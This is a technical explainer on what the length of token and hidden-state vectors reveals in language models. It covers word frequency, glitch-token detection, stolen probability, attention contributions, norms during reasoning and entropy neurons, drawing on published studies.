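Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that β does favour common tokens. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between β · **u**ᵢ and token frequency was 0.78. They then removed β and averaged the model's predictions over 5,000 text sequences. The table gives the divergence between this average and the unigram distribution.

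| Model | With β | Without β |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| BERT-large | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Without β, the models gave more probability to rare tokens and less to common ones. The effect was small in the two largest versions of GPT-2, so they must represent most of their frequency information elsewhere. BERT also has a separate output bias for every token, but removing it increased the divergence only to 0.23. A model with an output bias therefore won't necessarily learn to store frequency in it.

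Fine-tuning can change this frequency information. When Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the rank correlation between β · **u**ᵢ and word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while the correlation with frequency in the original corpus fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

The dot product with β can be positive or negative, but length loses this sign because it depends on squared components. If a common token has a component of 2 along β and a rare token has a component of −2, each component adds 4 to its vector's squared length. A model can therefore distinguish common tokens from rare ones very well along this direction even when their vectors are equally long.

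### A generative model in which common words are long

Arora and colleagues' model links vector length to word frequency without referring to gradients. In the model, a topic vector **c** of length 1 drifts slowly and makes some words more likely than others. The probability of a word with vector **v** is exp(**c** · **v**) divided by *Z*, the sum of this quantity over the vocabulary. Over a long text, the topic vector takes every direction equally often. The directions of the word vectors are also spread evenly, so *Z* is nearly the same for every topic.

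The frequency formula follows from averaging over topics. In a space with many dimensions, the values of **c** · **v** across topics follow approximately a bell curve with mean 0 and variance ‖**v**‖²/*d*. The average exponential of such a variable is the exponential of half its variance, so

$$p(w)\approx\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{c}}\left[e^{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{v}_w}\right]\approx\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{\|\mathbf{v}_w\|^2/2d}$$

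Taking logarithms gives the straight line between squared length and log frequency. For vectors with 300 entries, a word twice as common as another has a squared length about 416 greater (600 × log 2). Arora and colleagues checked the assumption about *Z* on their trained vectors by computing the sum for 1,000 random directions. Most values were within 10% of the average.

The same calculation shows why the model fits words such as *the* poorly. The standard deviation of a word's log probability across topics is ‖**v**‖/√*d*, so a longer vector makes a word both more common and more dependent on the topic. Under the model, the most common word would also be the most sensitive to topic, but *the* is common in almost any text. Arora and colleagues gave very frequent word pairs less weight in training, and suggest that this helps because very frequent words may not fit the model.

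In SGNS, the noise distribution lets common words have short vectors, and unfinished training can keep the vectors of rare words short. Arora and colleagues' formula includes neither effect, so it predicts that vector length rises steadily with word frequency instead of rising and then falling. In their derivation, the squared length of each word vector takes the place of GloVe's bias term.

A small change to the model also lets common words have short vectors. If the contexts have an average **m** that isn't zero, and a covariance matrix *C*, the same calculation gives

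$$\log p(w)\approx\mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{v}_w+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{v}_w^\top C\,\mathbf{v}_w-\log Z$$

With **m** = 0 and equal variance in all directions, this is the original formula. When **m** is not zero, a word can be common because its vector points along **m**, even if the vector is fairly short. The shift β in GPT-2 small contributes to the average **m** and favours common tokens in this way.

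The experiments with Coupled Adam support Arora and colleagues' model in one respect, because length increased with frequency only where the vectors were spread evenly, as the model assumes. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured evenness with the same ratio as Yu and colleagues, which also measures how close *Z* is to constant. In the small models, the ratio was between 0.10 and 0.44 with standard Adam and between 0.83 and 0.98 with Coupled Adam. But Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk correlated length with a token's raw share of the text, so their results don't test whether squared length rises linearly with the logarithm of frequency.

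## Can vector length reveal tokens a model hardly saw in training?

In a model with separate input and output token vectors, a very short input vector is a good sign that its token never occurred in training, if weight decay was shrinking those vectors. When a model uses one matrix for both, a vector's direction is a better clue than its length. Neither measure finds every token that causes faulty output, because models also fail on many tokens that did occur in training.

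### How unused tokens get into a vocabulary

Developers fix a model's vocabulary before training it, often using a different collection of text. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes as tokens and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. A string that is common in the text used to build the vocabulary therefore gets its own token and vector, even if the model's training text hardly contains it.

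Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across such tokens while clustering the token vectors of GPT models. The same strange strings kept appearing among the tokens nearest to the cluster centres, including *SolidGoldMagikarp*, *TheNitromeFan* and *cloneembedreportprint*. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat *SolidGoldMagikarp*, it output "distribute", and for *TheNitromeFan* it output "182". A GPT-3 model asked to repeat *StreamerBot* output "You're a jerk."

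They then tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary with similar prompts, and 374 still caused problems. They classed 241 of these as "merely confused" and the other 133 or so as "truly weird". Many of the "merely confused" tokens were pieces of words, such as *bsite*, which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

Commenters on the post traced several of the strings to r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards one comment at a time. Its most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments containing only a number. One commenter suggested that their usernames were common in the text used to build the tokenizer, but that the developers later filtered such comments out of the training text. *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* found sources for all but two of the GPT-2 glitch tokens that were still unidentified.

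Such a token can cause problems at both the input and the output of the model. Training has hardly adjusted its input vector, so later layers get little usable information about which string they are processing. The model has also learned to give the token a low probability in every context, which makes it hard for the model to repeat the token even when prompted to.

Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments of longer tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary contains both *GoldMagikarp* and *SolidGoldMagikarp*, and the shorter one is probably a step in building the longer one. If so, the tokenizer produces the shorter token only when *GoldMagikarp* appears without *Solid* in front of it. Other unused entries include placeholders that developers reserve and byte values that never occur in valid text.

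### The detection procedure

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a way to find under-trained tokens automatically. They first use the tokenizer to turn each token into text and encode that text again. If this doesn't return the original token, ordinary text can't produce it. They handle these unreachable tokens separately, along with special tokens and fragments of characters.

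Next they calculate an indicator from the model's weights. If the model has separate input and output vectors, the indicator can be the length of a token's input vector. Weight decay shrinks the input vectors of tokens that never appear in training, so a shorter vector suggests the token was trained less.

This doesn't work for an output vector, or for a vector used for both input and output, because training moves these vectors even when their tokens never occur. But it moves the vectors of all unused tokens in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo look for that direction, starting from a set *K* of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders.

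They first estimate the component that all output vectors may share, using the first principal component **c**, a direction of length 1 along which the vectors vary most. They remove it from every output vector **u**ᵢ, average the results over *K*, and measure how far each token's direction is from that average:

$$\mathbf{u}'_i=\mathbf{u}_i-(\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{u}_i)\,\mathbf{c},\qquad \bar{\mathbf{u}}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{j\in K}\mathbf{u}'_j,\qquad s_i=1-\cos(\mathbf{u}'_i,\bar{\mathbf{u}})$$

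A value of *s*ᵢ near 0 means that the token's output vector points in nearly the same direction as those of the unused tokens. The cosine does not depend on length, so the procedure does not use length for models with a shared matrix.

Whichever indicator they use, Land and Bartolo take the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary as candidates, or about 1,000 tokens out of 50,000. This cut-off keeps the number of tests manageable and is not an estimate of how many tokens are under-trained. They then give the model several prompts that should make it repeat the candidate. If the highest probability the model assigns to the token on any prompt is below 1%, they count it as confirmed as under-trained.

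### How well the indicators work

Land and Bartolo report results for 24 models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. In most models, the confirmed tokens made up roughly 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The tokens with the lowest indicator values were the most likely to fail the repetition test.

This agreement is weaker evidence if the indicator is computed from a token's output vector, because the repetition test also depends directly on that vector. The two should then agree to some extent, since an output vector that points the same way as those of unused tokens will usually produce a low logit. The length of a separate input vector is a more independent measure.

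Land and Bartolo could run a better check on OLMo because its training text is public. They compared the model's indicators with how often each token occurred in training and found that low values corresponded to rare tokens. They confirmed about 175 under-trained tokens, about 18% of the candidates. Liu and colleagues found an even clearer gap in OLMoE's input vectors.

### Where length misleads

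The input-length indicator relies on weight decay. Without it, an unused token's vector stands out only if training lengthens the other vectors enough. Land and Bartolo found the indicator less useful in models that don't apply weight decay to their token vectors. The later OLMo 2 doesn't either, so unused tokens in newer models won't necessarily have vectors near zero.

Common tokens, such as function words in word2vec or the most frequent output tokens in OLMo-1B, can also have short vectors. A search for the shortest output vectors could therefore return both very rare and very common tokens.

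A third problem arises when the vectors of unused tokens share an offset. Suppose they are all close to (3, 4), which has length 5, while three trained tokens have the vectors (1, 2), (−4, 3) and (0, 6). The shortest vector, with length 2.2, belongs to a trained token. The distance from (3, 4), however, is almost 0 for the unused tokens and at least 2.8 for the trained ones.

Rumbelow and Watkins similarly found that many of their strange tokens had vectors among the closest to the average of all the token vectors. They had first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest vectors. In GPT-J, an open model with GPT-2's tokenizer, the vector for *SolidGoldMagikarp* was about 0.06 from the average. One commenter attributed the pattern to GPT-2's use of a single matrix for input and output. Another replied that this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-J has separate matrices.

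### Does the method work on newer models?

Vector length can still reveal tokens that a model probably never saw. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) measured the token vectors of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has released. Of the 201,088 tokens listed in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, about 936 had vectors with lengths near 2, while the longest vectors had lengths above 200. The short vectors were almost all for reserved special tokens and single bytes, as one would expect if weight decay had shrunk the vectors of unseen tokens. A commenter objected that this explanation assumes that OpenAI applied decay to the token vectors and that the input and output matrices are separate.

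Most of the tokens that caused odd behaviour were elsewhere. The vocabulary contains many Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography sites, some with vectors about 200 long. Finke took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest vectors and asked several GPT-5 and gpt-oss models to translate each one, four times per model. The models translated some tokens correctly every time but failed on many others. Finke concluded that the unrecognized tokens were unlikely to have been in the training data.

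This conclusion conflicts with the explanation for the short group, because decay should also have shrunk the vectors of unseen Chinese tokens. These tokens may instead have occurred a few times, or only in spam that gave little clue to their meaning. Adam takes larger steps for rare tokens, which could have lengthened their vectors, but Finke did not test this.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports that groups of ethically concerning tokens accounted for some of the directions in which the vectors in Qwen2.5-1.5B's output matrix varied most. The paper interprets this as a sign that these tokens were over-represented in the training text, whereas it attributes glitch tokens to too few occurrences. Strange tokens in a vocabulary are therefore not always rare in the training data.

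More recent methods tend to look for failures in the model's behaviour. Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GlitchMiner* that detectors based on patterns in the token vectors may not generalize to other architectures. Their method searches for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible, and they report that it outperformed existing detectors on ten models from five families.

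Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Glitch tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 6,240 | 19.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 48,287 | 18.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 36,045 | 13.8% |
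| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 22,026 | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 15,878 | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 29,451 | 11.9% |

These shares are far higher than those in *Fishing for Magikarp*, mainly because the definition is broader. In each model, 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens failed only the counting test, which is difficult for language models even with ordinary words. The larger Llama model had 28% fewer glitch tokens than the smaller one, although both use the same vocabulary, so many of the smaller model's failures probably reflect its weaker abilities rather than missing training data.

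Tang and colleagues did not measure vector lengths, so their results don't show how many of these tokens the length indicator would find. Even a perfect detector of unseen tokens would miss those that appeared in training but that the models still can't spell or count. Tang and colleagues also cite user reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but outside researchers can't measure those models' token vectors because the weights are not public.

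One can work around many glitch tokens without changing the model. Tang and colleagues replaced each one with a sequence of other tokens that spell the same text, choosing the sequence that the model handled best in tests. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average. For example, one can split the fragment *rastructure*, which Qwen3.8-27B got wrong, into smaller tokens that the model handles correctly.

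### Tokens that can never be the top prediction

A token can also be hard to produce because of where its output vector lies relative to the others. Suppose a model has three tokens whose one-dimensional output vectors are −1, 0.5 and 2. If the hidden state is positive, the third token has the highest logit, and if it is negative, the first does, so no hidden state makes the second token the top prediction.

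With longer vectors, the same is true of any token whose output vector is a weighted average of the output vectors of other tokens. If the weights *a*ᵢ are not negative and add up to 1, the token's logit is the same weighted average of the other logits:

$$z_w=\mathbf{u}_w\cdot\mathbf{h}=\sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{h}=\sum_i a_i z_i\le\max_i z_i$$

Some other token is always at least as probable as *w*, so the probability of *w* cannot exceed 50%. The vector of *w* lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. A separate output bias for each token could remove the limit.

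*Stolen Probability* (Demeter et al., 2020) calls this the stolen probability effect, since the enclosed word loses probability to other words purely because of where their vectors lie. The paper's example is *America* in "the United States of America". The preceding words make *America* almost certain, but the model can't give it a high probability if its vector lies inside the hull.

A short output vector is more likely to be inside the hull, but length alone doesn't determine whether it is. A short vector can be on the edge if no other vector extends as far in some direction, and a long one can be inside if others extend further. Adding the same vector to every output vector changes their lengths but leaves the same tokens inside.

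The effect seems to be rare in transformers. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) cites a 2022 study by Grivas and colleagues, which concluded that it might occur in small recurrent networks but seldom does in modern transformers. The 2023 paper also reports running their code on two transformer language models and finding no word that could never be the top prediction. One likely reason is that the vectors have hundreds of entries, which gives each one far more directions in which it can extend beyond the others. If each vector had a single entry, only the tokens with the largest and smallest values could be the top prediction.

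Training pushes an under-trained token's output vector away from the hidden states, which can leave it outside the hull on the far side. Some hidden state would then make the token the top prediction, but the model may never produce such a state.

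## How does vector length vary inside a transformer?

The length of a hidden state depends on the token, its position, the layer and the model's design. Within a layer of BERT, common and rare tokens have hidden states of similar length. But after an attention head transforms these states, common tokens tend to have shorter vectors and so add less to the head's output. In some newer models, late-layer hidden states are longer when the model writes out its reasoning than when it answers directly, though differences between the two texts could explain at least part of this.

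### Choosing where to measure

Normalization removes most differences in length, so it matters whether one measures before or after it. BERT-base's hidden states have already passed through LayerNorm, which would give each a length of √768, or about 27.7, without its learned scale and shift. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured an average length of 19.9 for these states, with a typical deviation of about 12% within a layer. The deviation was 6% for the states entering the seventh layer and 23% for those entering the twelfth, whose lengths ranged from 4.1 to 32.8.

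GPT-2 does not rescale its residual stream, and Yamagiwa and Shimodaira cite a 2023 finding by Heimersheim and Turner that the stream's length grows exponentially with depth. Growth of 5% per layer, for example, would more than triple the length over 24 layers, so a length that is extreme in an early layer could be ordinary in a late one. Dividing each length by the layer's average makes layers easier to compare. It is safer to leave the first token out of that average, because its state can be exceptionally long in models of this kind, whatever the token is. Adding one state of length 3,000 to 99 states of length 100 raises the average from 100 to 129.

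Part of a state's length may also come from an offset that all tokens share. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira split the average squared length of a layer's hidden states into the squared length of their mean and the variance around it. The mean's share generally increased with depth in all six models they studied. Two late-layer states can therefore have similar lengths mainly because both contain the same large offset. Subtracting the layer's mean before measuring length would remove this offset.

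### How much each token contributes to attention

An attention head updates a token's hidden state with information from other tokens. For token *i*, it gives every token *j* that it can attend to a weight α, and these weights add up to 1. It also transforms each hidden state **x** with learned matrices, then adds up the weighted results:

$$\mathbf{y}_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(\mathbf{x}_j),\qquad f(\mathbf{x})=(\mathbf{x}W^V+\mathbf{b}^V)\,W^O$$

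Many studies use the attention weight α alone to measure how much a token contributes. Kobayashi and colleagues instead measure the length of the vector that the head adds for that token, which is α‖*f*(**x**)‖. The following made-up example shows how the two measures can disagree.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of *f*(**x**) | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
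| *the* | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| *guitar* | 0.10 | 6.0 | 0.60 |

The full stop has seven times the attention weight of *guitar* but contributes a vector little more than half as long.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much vector length varies by running 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The transformed vectors typically deviated from their average length by 22%, almost twice as much as the hidden states did. In one head, the transformed vectors ranged in length from 0.96 to 12.66.

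Most of this variation comes from the transformation, which stretches some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others in the examined heads. Two hidden states of equal length can therefore produce transformed vectors of different lengths if they point in different directions. A network can thus control how much a token contributes even when normalization makes the hidden states about equally long.

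BERT's inputs contain a marker at the start and a separator after each paragraph. Clark and colleagues (2019) found that many heads give separators large attention weights, although changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. They suggested that a head attends to a separator when it has nothing useful to collect, since the weights have to add up to 1 and a head can't give every token zero weight.

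Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. The transformed vectors of separators are short where their attention weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and transformed length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the opening marker, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The markers and punctuation therefore contributed far less than one would expect from their attention weights.

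More common words also tended to have shorter transformed vectors. The rank correlation between length and frequency rank, where rank 1 is the most common word, was 0.75. For attention weight it was only 0.06. Without the markers, commas and full stops, the correlations were 0.69 for length and 0.28 for attention weight. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that BERT reduces the influence of common words through length and not through attention weights. The weights may also contribute a little, given their 0.28 correlation, and a correlation can't separate the effect of a word's frequency from the effect of its informativeness.

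### A test on translation

Translation lets researchers check the measure against human judgements, because people can mark which source word corresponds to each translated word. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to translate German into English, then predicted these pairs by picking the token with either the largest attention weight or the largest contribution.

When the model has just read *a* and is about to predict *student*, a head may focus on the German word for either one, so they scored both possibilities. The table shows error rates (lower is better) for the best layer in each case, averaged over five training runs.

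| Measure | Match with the word just read | Match with the next word |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 29.8 | 47.7 |
| Length of contribution | 25.0 | 41.4 |

The length of the contribution did better in both cases. Its best result also beat the established alignment program fast_align, which scored 28.4, but not GIZA++, which scored 21.0 (lower is better). This is good evidence that transformed length adds useful information to attention weight.

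However, a larger contribution does not always indicate the correct word. The layer with the largest average contributions gave the best result for the word just read, but had an error rate of 83.0 for the next word.

The measure also ignores direction, so it shows how much a token adds to the sum but not how much of that remains after contributions cancel. If three tokens contribute (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), the first two vectors are the longest, but they cancel out and the head's output is (0, 1).

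### Do sentence encoders give informative words more weight?

When a network averages token vectors to represent a sentence, longer vectors contribute more to the result. For example, (3, 0) and (0, 1) average to (1.5, 0.5), which points closer to the direction of the longer vector. Kurita and colleagues tested whether contrastive training gives informative words more influence by making their vectors longer.

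The researchers used Integrated Gradients to estimate each word's contribution to the sentence vector, rather than measuring the vectors' lengths directly. They started from an input in which padding replaced every word, moved gradually to the real word vectors and added up the resulting changes in the sentence vector. Each word's contribution was the square root of the sum of its squared effects, divided by the average for its sentence. They compared these contributions with information gain, calculated from 3,000 sentences.

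The table lists R², the percentage of the variation in contributions that information gain explains, for some of the networks before and after contrastive training. SHAP is the alternative method for estimating contributions.

| Network before → after training | Sentence vector from | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT → unsupervised SimCSE | first token | 0.0 → 32.4 | 0.0 → 1.2 |
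| BERT → supervised SimCSE | first token | 0.0 → 30.8 | 0.0 → 19.1 |
| BERT → SBERT | average | 24.4 → 22.9 | 0.5 → 10.7 |
| RoBERTa → SRoBERTa | average | 4.2 → 31.4 | 0.0 → 14.4 |
| MPNet → all-mpnet-base-v2 | average | 0.6 → 21.6 | 0.7 → 30.8 |

An R² of 32.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57. In one example, contrastive training increased the contribution of *guitar* and reduced that of *is*.

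How a network forms its sentence vector also matters. Before contrastive training, information gain explained 24.4% of the variation in BERT when the sentence vector was an average, but none when it came from the first token. The increase for SimCSE therefore doesn't show that BERT's hidden states lacked this information before training. RoBERTa and MPNet are stronger evidence that training has an effect, because their scores rose under both methods while the sentence vector remained an average.

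With Integrated Gradients, a word's rarity explained its contribution better than information gain did in all nine contrastively trained encoders.

### Do common words have longer hidden states in BERT?

Two studies appear to disagree on how the length of BERT embeddings relates to word frequency. According to Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, Liang and colleagues (2021) found a negative correlation, whereas Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues (2023) found that the average length of a word's embeddings correlated with its frequency. Both studies examined the final layer.

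The most likely explanation is that they measured different quantities. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira treat the average squared length of individual hidden states as their counterpart to the 2023 measure, and the squared length of a token's mean vector as their counterpart to the 2021 measure. These two quantities can change in opposite directions. For example, a rare token might have the hidden state (10, 0) both times it occurs, while a common token has the states (12, 0) and (0, 12). The common token's states are longer (12 versus 10), but its mean vector, (6, 6), is shorter (about 8.5 versus 10).

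The token *had* occurred 56,623 times in Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's sample, and *wisconsin* only ten times. In the sixth layer of BERT-base, their individual states had similar typical lengths, 21.3 and 22.1, but the mean vector was shorter for *had* (15.7) than for *wisconsin* (20.0). The small sample for *wisconsin* accounts for only about 0.2 of this 4.3 difference in length.

Common tokens had shorter mean vectors at nearly every depth, but the length of individual states was weakly related to frequency in the middle layers, and the relation tended to become more positive in deeper ones. In a final layer, common words could therefore have longer individual states but shorter mean vectors, in which case both reports would be correct. However, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira chose their measures as substitutes for the earlier ones, so their comparison doesn't prove that Liang and colleagues measured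 the mean vector. Computing both lengths from the same final-layer states would show whether their relations with frequency really differ in sign.

Kobayashi and colleagues' result concerns yet another vector, so the answer for BERT depends on which one we measure:

| Vector | Length for more common words |
|---|---|
| Individual hidden state in the middle layers | about the same |
| Mean of a token's hidden states | shorter |
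| Hidden state after a head's transformation | shorter |

A relation between length and information gain would not predict the first row, but the evidence for such a relation in hidden states is weak.

### Are hidden states longer during reasoning?

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, propose that the length of a hidden state shows how intensively a model is reasoning. They studied Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, as well as several Llama models. For each test problem, they generated one response with written-out reasoning and one meant to give the answer directly.

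Zhang and colleagues first used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of reasoning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, or features, chosen from a large learned set. They trained one for each layer and selected the five features whose average activation increased most in the reasoning responses. They call these reasoning features. The tokens that activated them included logical transitions and intermediate conclusions, but the selection method would also pick up other differences between the two kinds of text.

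In the Qwen3 models, the activation of these features and the length of hidden states rose sharply in about the last quarter of the layers. Hidden states were also longer in the reasoning responses. In Qwen3-8B, they were longer throughout the responses at layer 34, and in Qwen3-4B the difference grew in later layers.

Zhang and colleagues then calculated rank correlations between length and the activation of the reasoning features across all layers, and between length and the entropy of the model's final prediction, using only the last quarter of the layers for the latter.

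| Model | Length and reasoning features | Length and output entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The first column is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities increase with depth. They could correlate strongly across layers even if length were unrelated to reasoning within any one layer. Length also affects the activations directly, because an autoencoder multiplies the hidden state by learned weights, so doubling the state's length roughly doubles many activations. A stronger test would compare tokens within a single layer and divide each activation by the length of its hidden state.

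In the second column, longer states tended to come with less confident predictions. This conflicts with one of the paper's explanations, that important tokens need more widely separated logits and therefore longer hidden states. Wider separation would normally make a prediction more confident, and these models apply a final normalization that removes the overall length before computing the logits. Neurons that lower confidence by adding length could produce this pattern, but the correlation doesn't show whether they do.

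### What does the proof establish?

Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. They assume that the average hidden state of a direct answer is a base vector **b**, apart from a little noise, and that reasoning adds another vector **r**. For the average state of a reasoning response, this gives

$$\|\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{r}\|^2=\|\mathbf{b}\|^2+\|\mathbf{r}\|^2+2\,\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{r}$$

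If **r** is almost perpendicular to **b**, the last term is close to zero, so the squared length increases by about ‖**r**‖². Under further assumptions about the autoencoder, total reasoning-feature activation then increases roughly in proportion to the square root of this increase in squared length.

The result depends heavily on **r** being perpendicular to **b**. If **b** has length 10 and **r** has length 5, a perpendicular **r** increases the total length to 11.2. With a cosine of −0.25 between them, the length stays at 10. Zhang and colleagues report that their measurements support the assumptions well enough for the argument. But any perpendicular addition would also increase the length, so the proof can't show that the addition represents reasoning rather than, for example, a different writing style.

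The proof is also about the length of the mean hidden state, whereas the plots and correlations use the lengths of individual states. A reasoning response could have longer individual states because its states vary more, even if the length of their mean does not increase.

### Other explanations for the longer states

Written-out reasoning contains different words from a direct answer. In the late layers of these models, words such as *if* and *but* tended to have long hidden states. If such words have long states in any text, a response that uses more of them will have a higher average length even if the model processes each word the same way. One could test this by giving a model the same text after an instruction to reason and after an instruction to answer directly, then comparing the states token by token.

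A token's position could also affect the length of its hidden state. Suppose hidden states had an average length of 100 in the first 200 tokens of any response and 120 afterwards. A direct answer of 200 tokens would then average 100, and a reasoning response of 1,000 tokens would average 116, even though the two would be identical at every shared position. The token-by-token plot for Qwen3-8B suggests that position isn't the whole explanation, because the reasoning states were longer at the same positions, but differences in wording could still contribute.

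An intervention gives more direct evidence that tokens with long hidden states matter. Zhang and colleagues multiplied unusually long hidden states in the last quarter of the layers by 0.1. In Qwen3-14B, doing this to even a small proportion of tokens severely reduced performance on reasoning tests. Shrinking the hidden states of the same proportion of randomly chosen tokens did much less harm.

However, shrinking a state does more than reduce the amount of reasoning. These models normalize the input to each layer, so the next layer receives almost the same vector as before, but its output changes the shortened state much more. The random control involves the same disruption, so the difference between the two results suggests that tokens with long states are especially important. It doesn't show whether they are important for reasoning in particular or for producing coherent text in general.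 A closer control would shrink states of ordinary length, using tokens of the same kinds at similar positions.

### Using length to improve answers

Zhang and colleagues used their findings to develop three methods that require no further training. Two of them respond to peaks in vector length as the model generates text. A length counts as a peak if it is above the middle half of the lengths in the current response by at least 1.5 times the range of that half. If the middle half runs from 100 to 120, for example, a peak is any length of at least 150.

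One method repeatedly passes the hidden state at a peak through the same layer until the state hardly changes or the repeats reach a set limit. Another adds a multiple of an earlier long state from the same response to the current state, using the earlier state with the highest cosine similarity to the current one. The third generates several responses and selects the one with the largest total hidden-state length, summed over all tokens and over the layers from a third of the way through the network to the end.

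The methods improved results by a relative average of 4.51% across all benchmarks, which would raise a score of 60 to about 62.7. On difficult tests such as the AIME mathematics competition, the average gain was 9.13%. These gains suggest that vector length can help decide where to intervene, but they don't show that it measures reasoning. For example, repeating a layer might also help at other tokens.

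The selection method is especially sensitive to the number of tokens in a response. In a single layer, a response of 1,000 tokens whose hidden states have an average length of 100 has a total of 100,000. A response of 1,500 tokens with an average of 80 has a total of 120,000, so the method would choose it even though its hidden states are shorter on average. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks has the same problem because it also uses the total for each response. They found higher totals on AIME and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, than on MMLU-Pro, but harder problems usually lead to longer answers.

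Choosing the response with the most tokens would be a useful baseline. If it worked as well as choosing the response with the largest total, the hidden states would add nothing to the selection. Zhang and colleagues say that length reflects both the difficulty and the subject of a task, and that it measures how intensively a model deliberates, not whether its answer is correct.

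## How can a model change its confidence but keep its prediction?

A language model can lower its confidence by adding length to its last hidden state in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. The final normalization then shrinks the rest of the vector, which brings all the logits closer together but hardly changes their order. In several models, a small group of last-layer neurons, called entropy neurons, does this. A longer hidden state therefore means less confidence when the extra length lies in those directions.

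### The arithmetic of an ignored direction

Split the hidden state **x** that enters the final normalization into two parts at right angles to each other: **r**, which the unembedding reads, and **n**, which it ignores. The dot product of **n** with every token's output vector **u**ᵢ is zero. With RMSNorm, and γ set to 1, the logit of token *i* is

$$z_i=\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\mathbf{x}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|}=\frac{\sqrt{d}\;\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\sqrt{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2+\|\mathbf{n}\|^2}}$$

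The ignored part appears only in the denominator, which is the same for every token. Compared with a state that has no ignored part, it multiplies all the logits by

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{r}\|}{\sqrt{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2+\|\mathbf{n}\|^2}}$$

If the two parts are equally long, this factor is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Logits of (4, 2, 0) then become (2.83, 1.41, 0), and the top probability falls from 0.87 to 0.77.

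| Ignored part relative to read part | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 2, 0) | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | (3.58, 1.79, 0) | 0.84, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 1 | (2.83, 1.41, 0) | 0.77, 0.19, 0.05 | 0.66 |
| 2 | (1.79, 0.89, 0) | 0.63, 0.26, 0.11 | 0.88 |

Normalization fixes the total length of the vector that reaches the unembedding, so the vector turns instead of getting shorter. Suppose a hidden state has three entries and the unembedding uses only the first two. RMSNorm changes (3, 4, 0) to (1.04, 1.39, 0). If a neuron adds 5 to the third entry, the state becomes (3, 4, 5), which RMSNorm changes to (0.73, 0.98, 1.22). Both results have a length of √3, but the second points 45 degrees away from the first. Its first two entries are smaller but still in the ratio 3 to 4, so the direction within the part the unembedding uses is the same.

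The total length of the hidden state doesn't alone determine confidence. A state with a read part of 5 and an ignored part of 5 has a total length of 7.1 and a factor of 0.71. Doubling the read part to 10 increases the total length to 11.2 and the factor to 0.89, so in this case the longer state gives a more confident prediction.

Shrinking the logits this way resembles raising the temperature, a setting that divides all logits by the same number when a model generates text. A factor of 0.71 corresponds to a temperature of 1.41. Users normally set one temperature for a whole text, but a neuron's effect can vary from token to token.

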